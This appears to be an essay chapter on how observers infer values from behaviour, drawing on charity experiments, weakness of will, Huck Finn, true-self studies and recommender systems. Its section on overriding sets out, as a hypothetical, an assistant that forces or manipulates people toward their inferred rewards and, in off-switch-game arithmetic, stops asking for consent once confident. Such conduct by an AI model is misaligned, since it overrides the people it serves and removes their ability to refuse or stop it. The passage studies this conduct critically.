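A woman gives $10 to a hospital during a fundraising visit that she would have paid up to $3 to avoid. An observer who ignores the pressure to give wrongly concludes that a dollar for the hospital is worth at least a dollar to her. Her neighbor, who values a dollar for the hospital at 60 cents, refuses and seems not to care, although the two have nearly the same values. If giving a dollar relieved more than a dollar's worth of pressure, even someone who cared nothing for the hospital would give.

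In the fitted model, 75% of the people approached had no altruism toward these charities, and half of the donors would rather have avoided the fundraiser. The 75% may still care about sick children. DellaVigna and colleagues point out that households that refused, or gave only under pressure, had probably given to other charities. Those households' concern for sick children may have been outweighed or already satisfied.

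People also go out of their way to avoid a request in public. In *Avoiding the Ask*, Andreoni, Rao and Trachtman (2017) placed Salvation Army bell ringers at one or both main entrances of a supermarket before Christmas. The bell ringers either stayed silent or said "please give". According to their 2011 draft, which covers more than 17,000 passings over four days, the spoken request raised donations by 75%. But Andreoni and colleagues also found that between 26.2% and 32.6% of people avoided the spoken request, while almost nobody avoided a silent bell ringer.

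A shopper who didn't care could walk past either kind of bell ringer, so the people who used the other door must have expected the words "please give" to affect them. The social-pressure explanation is that they dreaded refusing. Andreoni and colleagues prefer the explanation that people know a direct request will arouse their empathy, which will lead them to give. On this view, a shopper who used the other door resembles Beth, who took a longer route to avoid the donut shop.

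The comparison raises a difficulty for temptation models. An observer who interprets the shopper's detour the same way as Beth's will conclude that the shopper's considered preference is to keep the money and that giving is the temptation. But the shopper may equally be someone who thinks people ought to give and is avoiding a reminder of that. The detour looks the same in both cases, and whether giving in to empathy would be a mistake is a separate question.

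### Promising to give next week

Many people, like the man at the door, refuse to give on the spot but pledge to give later. In *Time-Inconsistent Charitable Giving*, Andreoni and Serra-Garcia (2021) report that about 30% of people agreed to give $5 to charity that day. Giving was 50% higher when the payment was due a week later, which would bring the share to about 45%.

This looks like the preference reversal of a hyperbolic discounter, whose early decision is closer to what they value. Andreoni and Serra-Garcia argue that existing models of self-control can't explain it. They propose instead that the social rewards of giving can begin as soon as a person decides to give, before any money changes hands.

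Suppose that agreeing to give immediately brings a man 4 units of credit, in his own eyes or other people's, and that paying $5 costs him 5 units on the day he pays. His present-bias factor is 0.7. Giving today is worth 4 − 5 = −1, so he refuses. Pledging to pay in a week is worth 4 − 0.7 × 5 = 0.5, so he agrees. He could make both choices without caring about the charity.

If many people are like this, 10% is far too low an estimate of how often people who don't care pledge. If the rate were 60%, a pledge from the man at the door would raise the probability that he cares to only 0.64, rather than the 0.91 calculated with the 10% rate.

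Asking a man whether he wants his pledge to be binding could help tell a lapse from a missing value. A man who cares about giving and expects to weaken has a reason to bind himself. If he pledged for the credit, he would rather be able to back out, since by payday he has already received the credit and only has the payment left to make. In a 2016 draft, Andreoni and Serra-Garcia linked the change of mind to a demand for flexibility, whereas self-control problems would typically produce a demand for commitment. This favors the view that many people pledge for the credit, although a man who cares but doesn't expect to weaken would also see no need to bind himself.

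The same draft found that a substantial minority of people had the opposite pattern and were tempted to give. An observer who relied on their advance decisions would underestimate how much they give on the spot. A rule that always trusts the earlier choice would therefore classify refusals as lapses for some people and gifts as lapses for others.

### Learning altruism from behavior

Researchers have also tried to learn altruism directly through IRL. Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, had 300 American adults play a cooking game in which each player made onion soup in one half of a kitchen. Participants began on the side where the onions were close to the stove. The other player had to walk farther, and participants could help by leaving onions on a bridge between the halves. Helping took time away from making their own soups. The other player was really a computer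 program, which called for help whenever it passed the bridge empty-handed.

In the first round, the 110 participants who identified as Latino shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup delivered, and the 190 who identified as White shared 0.14. The spread within each group was more than twice this gap, and the groups didn't differ significantly in the later round on the same side. The groups also had different proportions of men and women and different politics, both of which may have affected sharing.

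Oliveira and colleagues trained a separate reward function on each group's first round. On a scale where having onions in one's own pot was worth 1, the other player having an onion was worth 0.27 in the function learned from Latino participants and 0.08 in the one learned from White participants. The researchers then used these weights in a new task where an AI agent could keep its money or donate some to a poorer agent. The agent with the Latino group's weights donated more often. The researchers matched onions to money by hand and didn't check whether human participants from the two groups would differ in the same way.

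The planner is a maximum-entropy method, which, like Boltzmann rationality, treats departures from the best action as random. It cannot represent a player who wants to help but gets caught up in a 60-second race, so it would count every lapse of attention as a lack of concern. Of the 2,958 onion deliveries in the training data, 476, or about 16%, went to the bridge. Under a simple Boltzmann planner with β = 1, this implies that players valued using an onion themselves 1.65 units more than sharing it. But suppose that on half of the deliveries they didn't think of the other player at all. They would then have shared on about 32% of the rest, and the gap would be only about 0.75 units.

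A later part of the experiment shows how much the timing of observations matters. In the second round, participants played on the harder side, and the computer player either helped them or didn't. Those who got help shared about twice as much in the third round as in the first, while those who got none hardly changed. Both groups had experienced the longer walk, so that alone can't explain the increase. The participants who got help may have wanted to return the kindness, or they may have concluded that helping was normal in this game. An observer trained only on their third round would infer much more altruism than one trained only on their first, a few minutes earlier.

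Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, make altruism an explicit part of the reward function. With two people, each person's total reward is

own reward + λ × other person's reward

A positive λ means the person wants the other to do well, zero means indifference, and a negative λ means the person wants the other to do badly.

λ is hard to separate from the person's own tastes. A cook who passes ingredients to a colleague may want the colleague to succeed, or may just enjoy passing things. If the cook stops when working with someone who has no use for the ingredients, the first explanation is more likely. Villin and Dimitrakakis proved that watching each agent in two suitably different groups is enough to determine λ exactly, and the agent's own rewards up to a constant. In a simulated kitchen with three cooks, the error in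 estimating the cooks' own rewards was 0.016 when the observer saw all three pairings and 0.225 when it saw only one, on a scale where random guessing has an error of 1.

The proof assumes that agents choose by a version of the Boltzmann rule adapted to groups, in which each agent responds to how the others behave. Villin and Dimitrakakis also developed a method that assumes only that behavior is close to optimal. It performed best in their simulations, though they acknowledge that it may not capture human irrationality. Both methods can allow for occasional mistakes, but if a person regularly means to help and doesn't, both are likely to infer a lower λ.

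The experiment by Dana and colleagues shows how this can go wrong. If the payments are visible, the even split is worth 5 + 5λ to the chooser and the selfish option is worth 6 + λ, so anyone with λ above 1/4 should share. If the stranger's payments are hidden, taking the $6 without looking is worth 6 + 3λ on average. Clicking the button to look first, then sharing if there is a conflict, is worth 5.5 + 5λ on average. This is better whenever λ is above 1/4, so the same people should look and then share.

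Hiding the payments should therefore make no difference, but it cut the share of even splits from 74% to 37%. An observer using this model would conclude that about three quarters of people have a λ above 1/4 when the payments are visible, and just over a third when they are hidden. Random error can't account for this if it is equally common in both versions. The model needs to include a factor that differs between the versions, such as guilt, attention or a wish to look generous.

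Villin and Dimitrakakis also assume that a person's λ is the same toward everyone. The cooking game casts doubt on this, since participants became more generous after receiving help. Social pressure would cause a similar problem. Someone who helps only when the boss is watching would seem to have a high λ in one group and a low one in another, and a method that requires a single λ would have to attribute the difference to the person's other tastes. DellaVigna and colleagues could estimate social pressure separately because they gave some households an easy way to avoid the request. Participants in the cooking game could not avoid requests because the other player kept calling for help.

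## Whose judgment decides which conduct is a mistake

If a man thinks he should give money when asked but refuses anyway, most people would call the refusal his mistake. Models of weakness of will also treat a person's considered judgment as the value and whatever defeats it as the error. But in Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck's considered judgment is that he should turn in Jim, who has escaped slavery, and that judgment is worse than the sympathy that stops him.

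Huck, a boy from slave-owning Missouri, is helping his friend Jim escape from slavery. As Jim gets close to freedom, Huck's conscience starts to trouble him. He believes he is robbing Jim's owner, who has never harmed him, so he resolves to turn Jim in and paddles away from their raft to do it. Two men hunting for runaway slaves ask whether the man on the raft is white or black. Huck tries to tell the truth but can't, and says that Jim is white. He goes back to the raft feeling he has done wrong.

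Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, describes Huck's dilemma over Jim as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality. Huck's arguments all favor turning Jim in. He has only his feeling for his friend to set against them, and he thinks giving in to it is weak. The philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder later called such cases *inverse akrasia*, in which someone acts against their own judgment of what is best and does something better.

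Suppose each motive adds to the pull of an action, as judgment and temptation do in Gul and Pesendorfer's model. The numbers are made up.

| | Conscience | Sympathy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn Jim in | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Protect Jim | 0 | 5 | 5 |

An observer who treats Huck's sympathy for Jim as the temptation will correct for it as a weakness, even though it is the decent part of his motives. The observer will then conclude that Huck values turning Jim in and help him do so next time. Another observer, who treats the urge to turn Jim in as the temptation, will conclude that Huck values not turning him in, yet both observers predict the same behavior.

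Offering Huck a way to bind himself would not settle which of his choices was the mistake either. The diner who pays to have the cake removed shows that she regards it as a temptation. But Huck might well have bound himself to turn Jim in, since he felt "light as a feather" once he had resolved to do it.

Always siding with sympathy would be a bad rule too. Bennett gives the example of a sick child who clings to his mother and screams when she tries to hand him to the doctor. If she gives in to her sympathy, the child goes without treatment. Bennett thinks people should sometimes follow their principles instead, partly because principles guide them when they feel mean or depressed. But he admits that by a "bad morality" he can only mean one whose principles he deeply disapproves of. He uses his own morality to judge that Huck was right to act on sympathy and that the mother would be wrong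 to.

### Reasons a person has not put into words

Inverse akrasia need not involve morality. *acting rationally* (2019), a summary of a paper Arpaly published in 2000, discusses her example of Emily, a chemistry graduate student. Emily has always judged that she should finish her doctorate, but she grows restless and unhappy, and one day she quits. Her unhappiness is a response to good reasons for leaving, although she has never thought them through. Arpaly concludes that Emily quits rationally, against her own best judgment. In a later book, quoted in *Rational Akrasia* (2009), Arpaly adds that following one's best judgment can sometimes be much more irrational than acting against it.

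An observer with a model of temptation would probably mistake Emily's decision for weakness of will. She dropped a long-term plan on an impulse after sticking to it for years, much like a smoker who abandons an attempt to quit.

In *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, Holton doubts that Huck is a case of inverse akrasia. When Twain revised the episode for public readings, he had Huck admit that he "couldn't seem to tell" whether he was doing right or wrong. On this reading, Huck has no settled judgment to act against when he lies to the men. Holton also doubts that people can separate their sympathies from their moral beliefs. He compares sympathy to eyesight, which makes people believe what they see unless something overrides it.

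If Holton is right, the two columns of numbers are less separate than they look, because Huck's feeling for Jim is already partly a moral view. This picture of Huck is more believable, but it makes the observer's task harder, because Huck has no single considered judgment to find.

### Standards for choosing between motives

Philosophers and economists have proposed several ways to decide which of a person's conflicting motives should count. The table applies four positions to Huck and to the smoker who lights up on 90 evenings out of 100.

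| What counts | Huck | The smoker |
|---|---|---|
| The plan made in advance | Protect Jim by his first plan, turn him in by his second | Abstain, if the smoker resolved to |
| The desire the person wants to act on | Turn Jim in | Abstain, if the smoker wants the urge to lose |
| Only choices the person never reverses | No answer | No answer |
| No motive is the true one | No answer to find | No answer to find |

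Trusting advance plans is the natural way to correct for present bias. It suits a smoker who resolves every morning to quit, but it is harder to apply when a person's plans conflict. When Huck first met Jim on the run, he promised not to tell. He later resolved to turn Jim in, then broke that resolution too by lying to protect him. Holton thinks Huck was plausibly weak-willed both times. An observer who trusts Huck's plans will protect Jim or betray him, depending on whether it follows the first plan or the latest. Emily's case also counts against always trusting the earlier plan, since she made hers before she knew what graduate school was like.

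*Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between *first-order desires*, such as a craving for a cigarette, and *second-order desires*, such as a wish not to be moved by that craving. Frankfurt held that people make a desire their own by identifying with it. In his example, an unwilling addict is a "passive bystander" to the craving that moves him.

Frankfurt's standard fits the smoker who wishes to quit, and explains why a contented smoker with the same habits needs no correction. But Huck wants to obey his conscience. He tries to "brace up" and tell the men the truth, so by this standard the sympathy that stops him is not his own. Back on the raft, he gives up on trying to do right and decides to do whatever comes handiest. His second-order desire changes because he has already failed to act on it.

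A second-order desire, which is a desire about other desires, can also come from a bad upbringing. Brown mentions the philosopher Charles Taylor's view that authenticity is a moral ideal only if a person's second-order desires relate to publicly shared values. That condition would not help Huck, because his neighbors' shared values included support for slavery.

Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), tried to avoid judging between motives. They proposed that one option is better for a person than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If someone's choice between fruit and cake changes with only the framing or timing, the rule does not rank the two.

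Under this rule, an observer can't rank smoking against abstaining for someone who does both at home in the evening. If the smoker always buys the cheaper of two identical packets, the observer can conclude only that cheaper cigarettes are better. The rule also depends on what counts as the same choice. Someone who always smokes at home and never on a hospital ward makes consistent choices if smoking near patients is a different option from smoking at home. If the two places are only different settings for the same option, the choices conflict and the rule gives no ranking.

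Bernheim and Rangel allow an observer to discard choices made under a misunderstanding, such as those of the smoker who thinks the brand is harmless. In earlier work on addiction, they argued that cues like the sight of a packet can trigger mistaken drug use by disrupting the brain's forecasts of pleasure. Such evidence might justify discarding the evening cigarettes. But the observer would need to show that the forecast was wrong and not just that a cue had a strong effect, since Jim's grateful words also had a strong effect on Huck.

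In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden reject the search for a true preference. They argue that behavioral economists often picture a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and expect to find consistent preferences once the faults are removed. They see no psychological basis for this picture. For example, someone might choose cake when it is at the front of a cafeteria counter and fruit when the fruit is there. Even with unlimited attention and flawless reasoning, this person might want whichever food is more prominent, without making any error of logic.

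If they are right, an observer who splits a person's behavior into a reward function and a planner may be looking for a reward function that doesn't exist. This seems a fair description of Huck on the river, but it is less satisfying for the smoker, who complains about smoking and asks for help. Still, a friend can help someone who asks without first working out which of their desires is the real one.

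All four positions concern only what Huck wants, not what happens to Jim. Turning Jim in would be wrong even if it were Huck's deepest wish. An assistant that perfectly served Huck's values by any of these standards would still need some other reason to protect Jim.

### How observers' morals affect the diagnosis

Bennett says openly that he judges Huck by his own morality. Experiments suggest that most people do something similar when they decide who is weak-willed and which desires are really someone's own.

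May and Holton ran three experiments for *What in the world is weakness of will?*. In the first, 97 people read stories about breaking a diet, having an affair or losing one's nerve, and rated from 1 to 7 whether the character showed weakness of will. Characters who went against both a judgment and a resolution averaged 5.57, those who went against neither averaged 3.08, and those who went against only one fell in between. The second experiment, with 274 people, used a story about a man deciding whether to go skydiving. The order was similar, but every average was lower, and the man who went against both averaged only 4.01.

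They suspected that the scores fell because skydiving is morally neutral. In the third experiment, 117 students read about Phil, who resolves to spend an evening reading but gives in and goes out with friends. Depending on the version, the reading is for a French class or a neo-Nazi group he has joined, and his friends usually watch a movie or get drunk and pick fights with immigrant children.

| | Movie | Picking fights |
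|---|---|---|
| Resolved to read French texts | 5.23 | 5.73 |
| Resolved to read Nazi texts | 4.89 | 5.52 |

Students rated Phil just over half a point more weak-willed, on average, when the evening out was worse. This effect accounted for only about 3.5% of the variation in ratings and was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045). It is too small to explain the whole drop in the skydiving experiment, where average ratings fell by more than a point. Whether the resolution itself was bad made no significant difference. If people judge Huck the same way, they could still call him weak for abandoning his plan to turn Jim in, even though the plan was wicked.

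This experiment varied how bad Phil's conduct was, but it did not compare students with different morals. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) made that comparison when they asked which changes in people reveal their "true self", the deepest and most essential part of them. In their first study, 130 people read about someone who had changed for the better or for the worse, such as a neglectful father who became a caring one, or the reverse. Participants were more likely to attribute improvements than declines to the true self. In the second study, 201 people read about changes that liberals or conservatives would tend to welcome, such as an atheist becoming religious or someone who had denied global warming coming to support the environment. Participants tended to see a true self emerging when the change suited their own politics.

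Lee and Feldman repeated both studies with 803 Americans in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*. The table gives the effect sizes as partial eta squared, the share of variation a factor explains, excluding variation explained by the other factors in the analysis.

| | Original | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Good or bad change, choosing between true self and surface self | 0.39 | 0.20 |
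| Good or bad change, rated on a scale | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Match between the change and the participant's politics | 0.04 | 0.35 |

The first two effects shrank by a third to a half, as often happens when a larger study repeats a smaller one. The effect of politics grew almost ninefold. This may be partly because the original study made everyone choose between liberal and conservative, while Lee and Feldman also let people describe themselves as independent, which would leave two groups with clearer views. American politics may also have become more divided in the meantime. The replication is the better guide to the size of the effect because its sample was four times larger and the researchers fixed their analysis in advance. Chambers (2025), in *Successfully replicating positive evaluations of our "true selves"*, notes that liberals and conservatives both showed the pattern.

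The third study by Newman, Bloom and Knobe comes closest to Huck's predicament. Participants read about a man who believed that homosexuality was wrong but was attracted to other men. Liberals were more likely to think that the attraction belonged to his true self, while conservatives were more likely to think that the belief did. Both groups had the same facts but disagreed about whether the belief or the attraction was the mistake, just as an admirer of Huck and a Missouri slave owner would disagree about Huck.

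Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014) connected these judgments to weakness of will. In five experiments with materials from earlier studies, they found that people tend to believe in a virtuous true self, and that this belief helps explain why their own morals affect whom they call weak-willed. When someone gives in to a desire, observers who dislike the desire tend to see a failure of will, while those who admire it tend to see the person as following their true self.

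### Agreement as a standard

Armstrong and Mindermann hoped that researchers could identify a small set of the normative assumptions that let people agree about who is being irrational, and build these into machines. The belief that people have a true self that is good looks like one of these assumptions. It resembles Lewis's version of the principle of charity, and Lee and Feldman cite evidence that people of different ages and cultures hold this belief.

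People can all believe that everyone is good underneath and still disagree about what is good. Suppose 100 people judge the man in the third study, each according to their own politics. A system trained on their answers will learn that the man's error is his moral belief if 70 of them are liberals and 30 are conservatives, but that the same man's error is his attraction if the numbers are reversed.

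People can also be unanimous and wrong about which conduct is a mistake. Holton quotes Twain's memory of growing up in Missouri, where neither the newspapers nor the church found anything wrong with slavery. A panel of Huck's neighbors would have agreed that his lie was a lapse. Twain added that if the enslaved people objected, they wisely said nothing, so a survey of the town would have missed the people whose judgment mattered most.

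Agreement is more useful when the observers have different morals and the person being judged agrees with them. Liberals and conservatives might both think the smoker would be better off quitting, and the smoker thinks so too. But observers who value health might also call a contented smoker weak-willed, which would reflect their own values more than any weakness in the smoker. To check for this, a researcher could recruit judges who disagree about whether the conduct is good, and trust the diagnosis more if they still agree about whether it was a lapse.

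### When helping becomes overriding

An assistant that acts on its judgment of what counts as a mistake can do more damage than an observer who only forms such a judgment. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann describe an agent that can either leave a person to follow their usual policy or override them. If it overrides them, it can choose any reward function, and the person then maximizes it perfectly. The methods of overriding could range from manipulative advertising to drugs or brain surgery.

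The earlier phone game example depended on an unlikely theory of what the smoker wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann show that an irrational person is at risk even if the agent knows exactly what they want. The agent can choose the person's own reward function for them to maximize. The person then gets the highest possible total reward, which is always more than an irrational person's usual policy would bring.

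Suppose the smoker values an evening of abstaining at 1 and an evening of smoking at 0. Left alone for 100 evenings, the smoker abstains on 10 and gets 10. Forced to abstain every time, the smoker would get 100. An agent that maximizes the smoker's rewards will therefore use force, unless a gentler method works equally well. If the agent has decided that Huck's conscience is his real self, it has the same reason to make him turn Jim in.

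Armstrong and Mindermann define overriding as putting people in situations where their behavior leads to high regret by their own reward function. By that definition, forcing the smoker to abstain is not overriding because it leaves no regret, but leaving the smoker alone is, because it leaves 90 units of regret. They acknowledge that their framework has no natural default and does not yet capture self-determination or mental integrity. This gap is serious because most people would object to the force even if it worked.

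One reply is to include self-determination in the reward function. If losing the choice lowers the smoker's reward by c units an evening, the forced evenings are worth 100 − 100c in total, and leaving the smoker alone is better whenever c is more than 0.9. But someone has to estimate c, and they can't do that from the smoker's behavior alone.

Another reply appeals to uncertainty. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argued in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017) that a machine unsure of what a person wants has a reason to let the person stop it, because the person's decision carries information. In the smoker's case, suppose the agent gives probability p to the smoker valuing abstaining, and otherwise thinks the smoker values smoking by the same amount. Forced abstinence gains 90 units if the agent is right and loses 90 if it is wrong:

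value of forcing = 90 × (2p − 1)

Uncertainty by itself does not protect the smoker, because forcing has a positive expected value whenever p is above one half. Now suppose the agent first asks for permission, and the smoker gives the answer that serves their own values with probability r, whichever those values are. Then

value of asking = 90 × (p + r − 1)

Asking is better than forcing exactly when r is greater than p, meaning that the agent trusts the smoker's answer more than its own diagnosis. If p is 0.6 and r is 0.9, asking is worth 45 and forcing 18. If the agent later becomes 95% sure of its diagnosis, asking is worth 76.5 and forcing 81, so it stops asking and the smoker loses this protection. A model of weakness of will lowers the agent's trust in the smoker's answer, since it gives the agent a reason to discount what the smoker says when cigarettes are within reach.

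A designer could avoid this by always requiring the person's consent, however large the expected gain. The smoker would then keep smoking if they refused help, which is a real drawback, but an agent that misdiagnosed someone would do much less harm. The designer would still have to decide when to ask. The smoker may agree in the morning and refuse at nine o'clock, and Huck would have agreed to betray Jim if asked while paddling toward the shore. Huck's consent also could not justify anything done to Jim.

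### Recommendations and the authentic self

Recommender systems already influence billions of people without this kind of consent. Brown argues that these systems make it harder for people to act on their second-order desires, because they rely on clicks and viewing time, which are poor evidence of those desires. Brown recommends asking users what they want to see and letting them choose between competing filters, but many users ignore the controls they already have.

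Brown also thinks recommendations can help people understand themselves. The journalist Ellie House realized she was bisexual after Netflix kept suggesting series with lesbian storylines and Spotify offered her a "sapphic" playlist. In a fictional example, a married man called Hao notices how much of his feed is for LGBTQ+ people and begins to want to explore his own bisexuality.

Brown argues that clicks are poor evidence of who people are, but also that people can learn something true about themselves from a feed built largely from clicks. These arguments are in some tension. Brown's answer is that Hao and House don't simply accept what the system has inferred, but decide for themselves whether it is true. That is a sensible division of labor, but how an observer judges the outcome still depends on the observer's own morals. Brown describes Hao as becoming more authentic, whereas someone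 who cared more about his monogamous marriage might think the feed was tempting him away from it.

People can also draw false conclusions about themselves from their feeds. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim who sees a lot of content for conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative and starts to avoid her relatives, but the system recommended the content because of the neighborhood she lives in. Brown therefore wants systems to explain what they mean by "users like you", including whether those users behave like her or live near her.

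Giving people control and giving them explanations can have different effects. If House had chosen everything she saw, she might never have come across the playlist. If an assistant had asked Huck what help he wanted, he would probably have asked for the courage to tell the truth about Jim. It might have helped him more to hear that he had promised to protect Jim, that he felt sick when he set out to break the promise, and that he could question the rule he was trying to obey. Bennett thinks it never occurred to Huck that he could change the morality he had learned, and that he saw only the options of following it or giving up on morality altogether.
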